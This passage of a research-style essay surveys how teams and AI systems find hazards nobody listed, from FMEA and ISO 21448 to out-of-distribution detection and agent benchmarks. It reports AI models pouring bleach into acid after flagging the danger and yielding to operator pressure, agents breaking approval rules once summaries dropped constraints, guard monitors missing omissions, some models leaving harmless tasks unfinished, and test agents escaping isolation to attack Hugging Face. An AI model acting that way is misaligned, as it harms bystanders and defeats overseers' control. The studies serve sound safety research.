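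### Estimating what every list leaves out

Calculating the share of hazards that a team missed would require a complete list of hazards, which nobody has, so researchers rely on substitutes.

Later incidents can reveal hazards that a workshop missed. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Hospital staff know that patients sometimes miss doses, so this hazard was unmodeled only in that nobody had listed it. The sample is small, and incident reports omit anything that has not happened yet or that nobody reported.

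*An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a database that gathers failures from many FMEA studies and accepts new ones from users. A hospital can check its own list of failures against the database, but this won't reveal a hazard that every contributor missed.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of risks. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it infers what is missing from how often findings repeat. In the warfarin study, the SWIFT group found 32% of the risks on the FMEA group's list, counting partial matches as half. If it also found 32% of all risks, then its 61 risks give a total of about 61/0.32, or 190. The two groups together found about 110 different risks, so about 80 risks would be on neither list.

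That figure depends on what counts as a match. Counting only full matches gives a total of about 260, while counting partial matches as full ones gives about 150. The calculation also assumes that the groups worked independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. But an obvious risk is likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

A shared omission has the same effect. The task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both groups largely left these risks off their lists, and neither mentioned hygiene or needle safety. Even so, nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is mild false assurance, and a second group using the same diagram did not correct it.

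Researchers can also plant hazards and count how many an analyst finds. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) inserted hazards into simulated household scenes and tested AI models on them. The language model Qwen 2.5 72B reached 60.8% accuracy with a simple prompt and data about the scene, but only 44.4% with a more complex prompt. Researchers who plant the hazards know exactly what there is to find, but they can plant only hazards they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that an analyst would find others.

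### Unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers published in 2022, explicitly deals with unknown hazards. It covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to recognize an overturned lorry. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers use analysis and targeted tests to reduce the area of known hazardous scenarios. To find unknown ones, they use methods such as long road trials and randomly varied simulations. Once they discover a hazardous scenario, they can redesign the system or restrict its use. The standard allows some hazardous scenarios to remain unknown, provided there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

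This second kind of analysis can change a decision. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a driving feature that received the lowest rating under ISO 26262, meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Under ISO 21448, the same feature had a hazard serious enough to require assessing the remaining risk. The example assumes that this risk exceeded the acceptable limit, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that the feature was dangerous.

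The main difficulty is that nobody can tell how much remains unknown. Road trials can put an upper limit on the rate of harm even when the causes are unknown, but they require a lot of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a harmful event to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once per 100 million kilometres. A major software change could make much of that evidence out of date.

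Simulation is cheaper than road testing, but more runs will not reveal a problem with smoke if the designers included rain, speed and traffic but left smoke out. Road tests can reveal the problem if a test car encounters smoke and someone notices the near miss. Testing before deployment works best when developers can say where and how people will use the system, which is easier for a motorway driving feature than for an agent that can use any website.

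### Benchmarks and hazard analysis for AI

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, of which 170 tested well-understood risks. Of the remaining 40 benchmarks, 33 covered risks that people had anticipated but did not understand well, and many of these benchmarks used automated search to find new versions of known attacks. Another five covered problems that researchers had documented but safety testers had neglected, such as poor performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

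Two studies looked for unforeseen risks. In one, researchers had a language model write new tests, and in the other, they let several AI agents interact. Yu and colleagues credit such work with finding that some behaviours get worse as models grow, and that groups of agents can follow one another like a herd.

Two of 210 benchmarks is a very small share, but it probably understates how much people search for unforeseen risks. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so its designers have to know what they are testing. Open-ended searches by experts often produce no benchmark. A clearer failing is that only 72 of the 210 explicitly state which risks they cover. Yu and colleagues recommend listing the excluded risks too, which would record some of the gaps for anyone relying on the score.

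Developers' procedures are also fairly informal. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. As a demonstration, Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The analysis identified unsafe actions by people and by the surrounding software that a test of the AI model alone would not reveal, such as a team shutting the system down too late, or a request for human review arriving after the code has run.

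The demonstration began with a list of 18 hazards that Mylius assumed another team had already drawn up, so it mostly tests how well STPA finds causes of known hazards. It also had no comparison group. A pilot at Google that Mylius cites is better evidence of practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Because those incidents had happened, the importance of the defects did not depend only on the engineers' judgment.

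### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models could reduce the work these searches take. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four of them on software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already carried out two such analyses of this software, one of which listed 290 failures. The models proposed 190 failures. The experts rejected 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed.

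Three of the 79 exceeded the high-risk threshold, or one for every 63 proposals. All three concerned responsibility, such as a user skipping a check because they believed the software or a colleague had done it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a failure in an earlier analysis, although they attribute it to a different cause. The language models were poor at ranking risks, with average scores about three times as high as the experts'. The study did not measure how many of the experts' earlier findings the models would have missed, so it supports using the models to extend a human list, but not to replace one.

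Language models also do well when people provide the structure. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people supplied the control diagram and the first two steps of the analysis for an automatic braking system. Of the 50 unsafe control actions the model listed, reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They found 49 of 50 loss scenarios useful. The example comes from the STPA handbook, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

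Results are weaker when language models do the whole job. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a piping diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available, so these rates may be out of date. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA alone.

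On *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of 3,000 industrial cases based on ISO 26262, language models had particular trouble interpreting a hazard in its context and judging whether the people involved could still avoid harm. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently help.

Repeated questioning can increase coverage, but it can also produce more false leads. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), recall on an STPA task levelled off at about 92%, while the share of correct answers fell as the number of queries grew. Recall was measured against a finite reference answer, so hazards outside that answer did not count as misses.

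Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that prevents one kind of omission. For every control action in a system diagram, the tool creates a slot for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe, so a diagram with three controllers and two actions each produces 24 slots. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The researchers call this "completeness by construction". But a language model also draws the diagram, and if it leaves out the supplier's program that reads the price list, the tool creates no slots for that program.

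False leads are tolerable before deployment because experts have time to discard them. They are a bigger problem if the same language model guards a working robot. In *SafetyALFRED*, nearly all the AI models reported risks in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted none. A robot that stopped for every reported risk would get little done, and its users might start to ignore the warnings.

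A language model's general knowledge can still help find what the system description omits. The model may suggest that programs outside the company might be reading the shared store, even if no document mentions any. Someone would then have to check the connection logs, where the supplier's computer might appear.

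## Run-time alarms for situations outside the model

Some hazards will still be missing from the robot's checklist when it starts work. An alarm that runs alongside the checklist might catch them if it does not need an entry for each one. Anomaly detectors compare each new input with the training data and flag whatever looks unfamiliar. A language model draws on general knowledge, so it may flag pouring bleach into acid as dangerous even if nobody wrote a rule against it.

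### A class for unknown inputs

An ordinary image classifier can assign only the classes in its training data. It computes a number called an activation for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A picture that fits none of these classes still gets one of their labels, often with high confidence.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), adds a class for unknown inputs to a trained network. For each existing class, it averages the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly, measures how far each image's activations are from that average, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. OpenMax then uses this distribution to check whether a new image's distance from the class average would be extreme for a real member of the class. If so, it reduces that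 class's activation and gives the difference to "unknown".

Suppose a warehouse camera has three classes and photographs an object that resembles a crate but lies far from the average crate:

| Class | Activation | Softmax probability | Revised activation | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 6 | 97.6% | 1.8 | 7.3% |
| Pallet | 2 | 1.8% | 2 | 8.9% |
| Person | 1 | 0.7% | 1 | 3.3% |
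| Unknown | none | none | 4.2 | 80.5% |

In the last step, according to *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), the classifier rejects an input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold. It would reject this object even if no one had named it in advance. However, Bendale and Boult suggest tuning the method on sample images from outside the known classes, so it still depends somewhat on a guess about what unknown inputs will look like.

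### Scoring how familiar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector keeps the original classes and gives each input a score. The simplest common score is the classifier's highest softmax probability. The designer picks a threshold that, say, 95% of ordinary images pass, and the detector flags every image that scores lower. If that threshold were 70%, the object in the table would pass, because the classifier gave "crate" a probability of 97.6%. Another method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features usually vary together.

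In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures unfamiliarity. Confidence reflects doubt about which known label fits, so it can be low for a photo of two familiar objects and high for an unfamiliar object. Distance depends on features the network learned to tell its own classes apart, which may not separate those classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained classes only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

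### What ordinary data cannot teach

A detector could instead learn how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, but it may rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model, which learns a probability density over images, on small photos of animals and vehicles. The model rated photos of house numbers as more likely than new photos of animals and vehicles, at 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46 (lower means more likely). Two other types of generative model behaved the same way.

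Li and colleagues use an example to explain why a better model of ordinary data may not help. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary values gives −2 and 2 the same density, so an alarm based on it treats them alike. But foreign values are common near 2 and almost never occur near −2. Telling the two apart requires information about the foreign source, which the ordinary data don't contain.

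Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, using only ordinary training data, gets ever closer to the best available detector as the data grow, for every combination of ordinary and foreign inputs in a stated range. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the range includes all combinations, except in trivial cases where the available detectors all flag the same inputs.

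Foreign images are hard to detect when they share features with ordinary ones. Suppose 10% of ordinary images and 50% of foreign ones are blurred, and let α be the share of foreign images in use. Accepting blurred images means wrongly accepting 0.5α of all images, and flagging them means wrongly rejecting 0.1(1 − α), so flagging produces fewer errors only if α is above one sixth. The training data contain no foreign images, so the algorithm cannot learn α or the 50% figure from them, and it returns the same detector whatever those values are. The argument about two worlds with the same record applies here, with the training data as the record.

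Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and foreign inputs do not overlap, but they found conditions under which it is learnable, for example when foreign images clearly differ from ordinary ones in content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar results when detectors are judged by how well they rank inputs, without a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection works reasonably well in practice, and that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which does not require one rate of learning for all cases. Together, the theorems rule out a general guarantee but not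 a good detector for a particular job.

### Detection rates since 2025

Recent results fit that picture. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses an AI model that links images with text. With the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images pass, it missed these shares of foreign images:

| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Handwritten digits | 0.0% |
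| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Textures | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other everyday classes) | 37.3% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (similar objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 60.9% |

A detector's success on one test is also a poor guide to its success on the next. The main finding of *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) is that rankings of such detectors do not transfer. Detection improves only slowly as AI models get larger. Li and colleagues estimate that any detector using the features of even a very large model trained on internet-scale data would still have more than 5% error on a hard test. *OODBench* (2026) reports that large models that handle images and text also do significantly worse on hard unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones.

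Li and colleagues also tested a catch-all class. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the catch-all class, because they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there. As with OpenMax, what the alarm caught depended on the chosen examples.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

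Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Let π be the probability of a hazard, d the share of hazards that the detector flags, and f the share of safe cases that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 crate placements involve a hazard:

| Detector | Hazards caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
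|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 40% of hazards and 5% of safe cases | 4 | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Flags 99% of hazards and 1% of safe cases | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flags 99% of hazards and 0.01% of safe cases | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

The top row is close to what Li and colleagues measured. Across 14 image classifiers, the detectors based on the classifier's outputs missed on average more than 60% of foreign images when they flagged 5% of ordinary ones.

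An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In the middle row, an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 0.01% to about 1%. If a placement has a benefit of 1 and a hazard causes a loss of 50, the robot should decline only when the probability is above 2%. If it could only go ahead or give up, it should therefore go ahead despite the alarm. With a loss of 10,000, it should give up. A check that would reveal any hazard is worth up to about 0.5 units when the loss is 50, because it avoids the expected loss from going ahead. When the loss is 10,000, the check is worth up to about 1 unit, because it lets the robot make the safe placements it would otherwise give up.

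### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

The base-rate example generously assumed that hazards are the cases a detector tends to flag. Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether it is dangerous are separate matters:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Looks unfamiliar | A crate in a new colour | Smoke in the aisle |
| Looks ordinary | A sound shelf | A shelf with loose fixings inside the wall |

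An anomaly detector is most useful for the smoke, which it can flag even if the designers never considered fire. This is an exception to the rule that hazards without an entry give no warning. The new crate causes a false alarm that better detection would not prevent, because the crate really is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want an AI model to cope with such changes, as when a medical model receives scans from a different hospital. In their tests, training a network to be uncertain about outliers, a common way to improve detection, cut accuracy on altered but recognizable images by more than 10%.

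The loose fixings cause no alarm because the camera cannot see inside the wall. A sensor that measured movement in the fixings might help, but someone would first have to think of installing one. A hazard in full view can also look ordinary. If the training images include weak shelves that happened not to fall that day, a weak shelf is a familiar input.

### Language models that notice unlisted dangers

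A language model's general knowledge can supply some of what the training images leave out. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses this knowledge to improve its results without any real examples of images foreign to its training data. A language model can also judge danger directly. Developers already use such models to extend hazard lists before deployment, and a robot could also use the same knowledge while it works.

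A safeguard that uses a language model may warn of a hazard it has no entry for. A safeguard's model covers everything the safeguard can represent, and a language model can represent the reaction between bleach and acid without a rule that mentions it. Such a safeguard therefore has far fewer unmodeled hazards than a checklist. But the language model may still fail to identify a hazard at the right moment or act on it.

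*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured both. The benchmark has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless request dangerous. In one, a robot has to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt tested six AI models over 11,480 episodes, including safe versions of the tasks. In single-turn episodes, the model read a description or looked at an image and gave one answer. In closed-loop episodes, it controlled the robot one command at a time and received feedback after each.

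The models took the dangerous action in 21% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 43% of closed-loop ones. In those unsafe episodes, they had treated the hazard as follows:

| Before the unsafe action | Single-turn | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the hazard | 90% | 55% |
| Mentioned it, but not as a hazard | 7% | 13% |
| Did not mention it | 3% | 32% |

Multiplying these shares by the rates of unsafe action gives the frequency of two kinds of failure. The models flagged a hazard and went ahead anyway in about 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 24% of hazardous closed-loop episodes. They went ahead without mentioning the hazard in about 0.6% and 14%, respectively. Going ahead despite a flagged hazard was therefore more common in both settings, but hazards that the models never mentioned accounted for more than half of the increase in unsafe action from single-turn to closed-loop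 episodes.

That increase may be partly an artefact. The classifier that looked for mentions received the complete answer in single-turn episodes but only the text before the dangerous command in closed-loop ones. A model may also detect something without writing it down, and the two GPT models rarely returned their reasoning.

The rise in unsafe actions came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe actions rose from 2% in simple chat questions to 80% when it controlled the simulated robot arm. The other three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had no measurable increase. The GPT models acted unsafely in at most 10% of hazardous episodes in every setting, but they left 19% to 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

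SayDo shows that language models can recognize many hazards that appear in no instruction. It is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody knows of, because its dangers are common knowledge in laboratory and household safety, and the model's input always includes the clue to each one. The wording of that input also mattered. In one task, the "mug" is a picture on a monitor, and a robot that tries to grasp it damages the screen. A text log described the mug as "on the screen", and most models took it for a real mug standing on the monitor. The models acted unsafely in 50 of 60 episodes with the log and 30 of 60 with camera images.

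### Acting on what a model has noticed

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described the chlorine gas from mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid as "a genuine hazard worth flagging". It then poured the bleach and told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." The model needed a rule that a flagged hazard stops the action. A list of chemical hazards would not have helped, because the model had already identified this one.

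Social pressure had a similar effect. In 41% of all unsafe episodes, the model first refused, then gave in when the operator insisted. Most of these reversals followed a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. In closed-loop episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous request only twice in 220 attempts, but gave in to pressure in 54 more. Alt suggests that robots accept an override only if the operator acknowledges the specific hazard.

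Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found the same gap in software agents that used AI models from 2023 to early 2025. In one example, which resembles the file agent, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The models recognized the risk more than 98% of the time when a question described such an action in general terms, and 78% of the time on average when they read a full record of an agent taking it. When they had to choose the next action themselves, they acted safely only 13% of the time. That last figure understates how often agents act safely in general, because Tang and colleagues built the tests from runs in which earlier agents had made mistakes.

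When the same language model separately reviewed each proposed action, first restating the situation in general terms, the share of safe actions rose from 18% to 80% for Claude 3.5 and from 5% to 45% for Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it when proposing actions. A reviewer based on the same model will still tend to miss hazards that the model does not recognize at all.

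### Physical dangers without warning words

A monitor may also react to words such as "knife" without understanding what is dangerous. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,139 written records of agents at work. A language model read each record turn by turn and could interrupt at any point. The best time to interrupt was after the first sign of danger but before the harm became irreversible. The highest-scoring model interrupted in that window and named the right type of danger in 40.7% of cases. Every model interrupted too late in less than 2% of cases, but on average the models interrupted too early in 47%.

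In one example, an agent sets an autoclave, a device that sterilizes equipment with steam, to an unsafe temperature. The record includes rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal, but no word like "explode". Smaller models missed the danger and often invented a chemical hazard, while larger closed-weight models inferred that the heat would raise the pressure too far.

Sun and colleagues then replaced hazard words throughout the benchmark with neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had interrupted too early in about 730 records, and without the hazard words it interrupted within the right window in 115 of them. The open-weight model QwQ-32B had interrupted too early in about 700 records and corrected only 27. The difference supports their conclusion that some models rely more on keywords than others, though Gemini still corrected only about one early interruption in six.

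The scores need some caution because many of the 16 models are now well behind the best available. The top scorer, GPT-4o, also drafted the answer key, which may have favoured it, although a second AI model and human reviewers checked the labels. The models did worst on gaps in safety procedures, where they caught in time and correctly identified between 0% and 33% of cases.

### Required actions that an agent leaves out

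A gate has nothing to check if the danger comes from a step the agent never takes. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "Remember me" option to a website's login. Every action the agent took was permitted and the new feature passed its tests, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could still open the account.

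Such omissions are common in code. Among runs that produced working software, 46% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's and 57% of GLM-5.3's left out a required safety step, and 34% and 30%, respectively, included a forbidden action.

Existing guard models, language models that watch for unsafe behaviour, mostly missed these omissions. Feng and colleagues tested three of them on 120 runs with missing steps and 120 without, and none found more than 5.6% of the missing steps. General-purpose models did better, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 49%. A small model that Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 artificial examples found 58%, which suggests that existing guard models scored low partly because of what their developers trained them to look for. The small model's advice also raised the share of tasks that a coding agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

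The base-rate problem applies here too. Claude Opus 4.8 reported something missing in 93% of the incomplete runs and 21% of the complete ones. About 82% of its warnings are correct if half of all runs are incomplete, as in these coding tests, but 0.4% are correct if one run in 1,000 is incomplete.

Robots have similar trouble with follow-up steps such as closing the refrigerator or turning off a tap. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 25 household task combinations. The best model completed 28% of them safely when the instructions stated the safety requirements, but no model using the same basic method completed more than 1.3% safely when the instructions omitted those requirements. The tasks were already hard because the robot had only one arm and had to search for objects, but the drop shows that these models seldom supplied the missing requirements themselves.

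### Constraints lost in summaries

An agent can also lose a constraint that someone wrote down. A long task produces more text than a language model can process at once, so the software replaces the agent's history with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary leaves out "do not touch the billing folder", the constraint becomes unmodeled, and the agent has no entry marking the folder's status as unknown.

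*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how many user constraints were lost in summaries of 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 constraints. The summaries lost 19% overall, but the rate was 6.2% for constraints about what to build and 36.8% for those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature request from its own unfinished code, but the code rarely shows what the user had forbidden. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so the losses add up.

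*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when a summary of their history leaves out the constraints they were given. The agents had legitimate jobs, such as preparing to restore an earlier version of a live service, and were told to wait for approval before going further. An unauthorized shortcut was available, but they could finish properly without it. Across four types of task, the agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary left out the constraints, and in none when it kept them. The researchers chose tasks with high violation rates and deleted the constraints on purpose, so the 87% does not estimate how often agents break rules in normal use. The comparison shows that the missing constraints caused the violations, and that shortening the history did not cause them by itself.

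*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from language models' tendency to overlook instructions in long texts. More careful reading may prevent a model from overlooking an instruction, but the model cannot follow one that has been deleted. Ying and colleagues recommend storing permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions separately from the history that the software summarizes. A program can also compare the constraints before and after each summary, while it still has both versions.

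## Learning about missing constraints from operation and incidents

A hazard that no analyst listed and no alarm flagged may first become known when it does harm. For example, a warehouse whose model has no entry for shelf load may add one only after a weak shelf comes off the wall. For a model to be corrected this way, an outcome has to contradict it, and people have to notice the contradiction, identify its cause, and change the model.

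The process can break down at any step. A weak shelf may hold for years, so nothing contradicts the checklist. Even if the shelf falls an hour after the object is placed, that doesn't contradict the checklist, which covers only the moment of placement. A shelf that sags without falling gives the same information as a fall without the damage, but someone has to look up to notice it.

The cause of an accident can be hard to identify because many explanations fit it. Staff may blame a heavy crate when a water leak had loosened the shelf's fixings. If they respond by adding a weight limit, the robot will keep putting light crates on other shelves below the same leak. Staff may also identify the right cause but replace the shelf without updating the checklist.

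### How long discovery can take

Discovery may also take too long, or never happen. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) studied a related problem, in which an agent has not discovered all the actions open to it, and worked out when its search is bound to succeed. They used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such move. Their agent realizes that there may be actions it doesn't know about, and it has an extra action, "explore", that may reveal one.

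The discovery probability D(j,t) is the chance that the agent's tth exploration in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the first t − 1 explorations revealed none. The results depend mainly on D(1,t), the case with one action left to find. The chance that T explorations in a row all fail is

(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,T)).

Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most exp(−Σₜ D(1,t)). If the sum grows without limit, the chance of failure falls to zero. If the sum is finite and every term is below 1, the product stays above some positive number, however long the agent explores.

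Halpern and colleagues turn this into a result about rewards, for cases where an undiscovered action could beat everything the agent already knows:

- If every D(1,t) is below 1 and their sum is finite, no method is guaranteed to come near the best policy. The shortfall has a fixed size that more exploration cannot remove.
- If the sum is infinite, a method they call URMAX comes as near to the best policy as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

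*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) restates that this can be done in polynomial time exactly when the sum of the first T terms is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

Two series can look alike even though only one has a finite sum. If D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1)², the terms 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64, and the product simplifies to (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which is always above one half. If D(1,t) = 1/(t + 1), the sum of the terms 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, roughly as ln T, and the product is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero.

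| Explorations | Chance of finding nothing, D = 1/(t + 1)² | Chance of finding nothing, D = 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The second series also meets the condition for polynomial time, since cutting the chance of failure to δ takes about 1/δ explorations. But an infinite sum can still grow too slowly to be useful. If it grows only as ln(ln T), the chance of failure falls roughly as 1/ln T. Ignoring constant factors, the agent needs about 22,000 explorations to cut that chance to 10%, and about 3 × 10⁴³ to cut it to 1%.

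The impossibility result holds even if the agent knows how many actions are missing and what the best one would earn, just as a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof would be and still never find it.

The theorem takes D as given, which limits its use. Halpern and colleagues treat D as the agent's own estimate and give examples of how it might change. D rises for someone looking for the power button on a phone, because each failed press leaves fewer places to try. It stays constant for random tests in a fixed space, and falls for someone hunting for a proof that may not exist. Nobody has a comparable estimate for hazards that no one has thought of. A record of past searches could not show whether the sum is finite either, because that depends on terms beyond the end of any record.

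### When the missing item is a hazard

The theorem concerns useful actions the agent has not discovered. If the agent never finds a better action, it keeps earning the same reward as before. A missing hazard is usually a fact about an action the agent already uses, such as putting a crate on a shelf, and that action looks better than it is until someone discovers the hazard.

Exploring is also harmless in the theorem. It may take time, but it leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can fail 1,000 times and try again. The reward is an average over a long run, so early losses hardly count. But a robot that discovers a weak shelf by loading it changes the state permanently, and later good placements can't make up for a loss large enough to end the run.

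The negative half of the result carries over easily. If "explore" means a safe inspection, and the chances of finding a given hazard add up to a finite sum, there is some chance that inspection will never reveal it. The positive half carries over only if the agent can wait while it searches. Suppose the robot inspects a shelf once before every placement, the tth inspection reveals the weakness with probability 1/(t + 1), and each placement before the weakness is found has a 1% chance of bringing the shelf down. Inspection would eventually find the weakness, but there is about a 3.7% chance that the shelf falls first. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance that the shelf falls first is about 52%.

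Rong and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using simulation, through which a robot can become aware of useful actions. They count an action as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it out of control or changes nothing. Most of the things a robotic helicopter could do would crash it, but a simulated crash does no damage. Simulation therefore helps robots learn to fly or walk, as long as the simulator includes whatever causes the crashes.

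### The 2018 Uber crash

Investigations of real incidents help show where the process fails. The remedy depends on whether nobody had imagined the missing constraint, people had assumed it was satisfied, or someone elsewhere already knew about it, so it is worth asking which was true in each case.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her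 path, so it did not detect her steady movement into the car's lane. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. A built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent needless emergency braking, then postponed braking.

Every driver knows that people sometimes cross the road in the wrong place, and Uber's engineers surely knew it too, but the software's model did not account for it.

Uber had also assumed that the operator in the driver's seat would watch the road. The operator was looking at a phone, which the board named as the probable cause of the crash. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had the means to check on its operators afterwards but rarely did so. It treated a false assumption as fact, and could have corrected it by looking at information it already had.

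Uber later changed the software and replayed the sensor data from the crash through it. The company said the new version would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Adding an entry can therefore work very well against the hazard that prompted it. The replay is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual road user, because the engineers knew what they were looking for.

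### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, sent researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behavior. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated from the others, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

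The tests relied on the agents being unable to communicate, and people at first assumed that this constraint was satisfied. But the agents all installed software from the same server, which METR understands was not designed to keep its users apart. By the summer, some people at OpenAI had evidence that the agents could communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led responders to the board again, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

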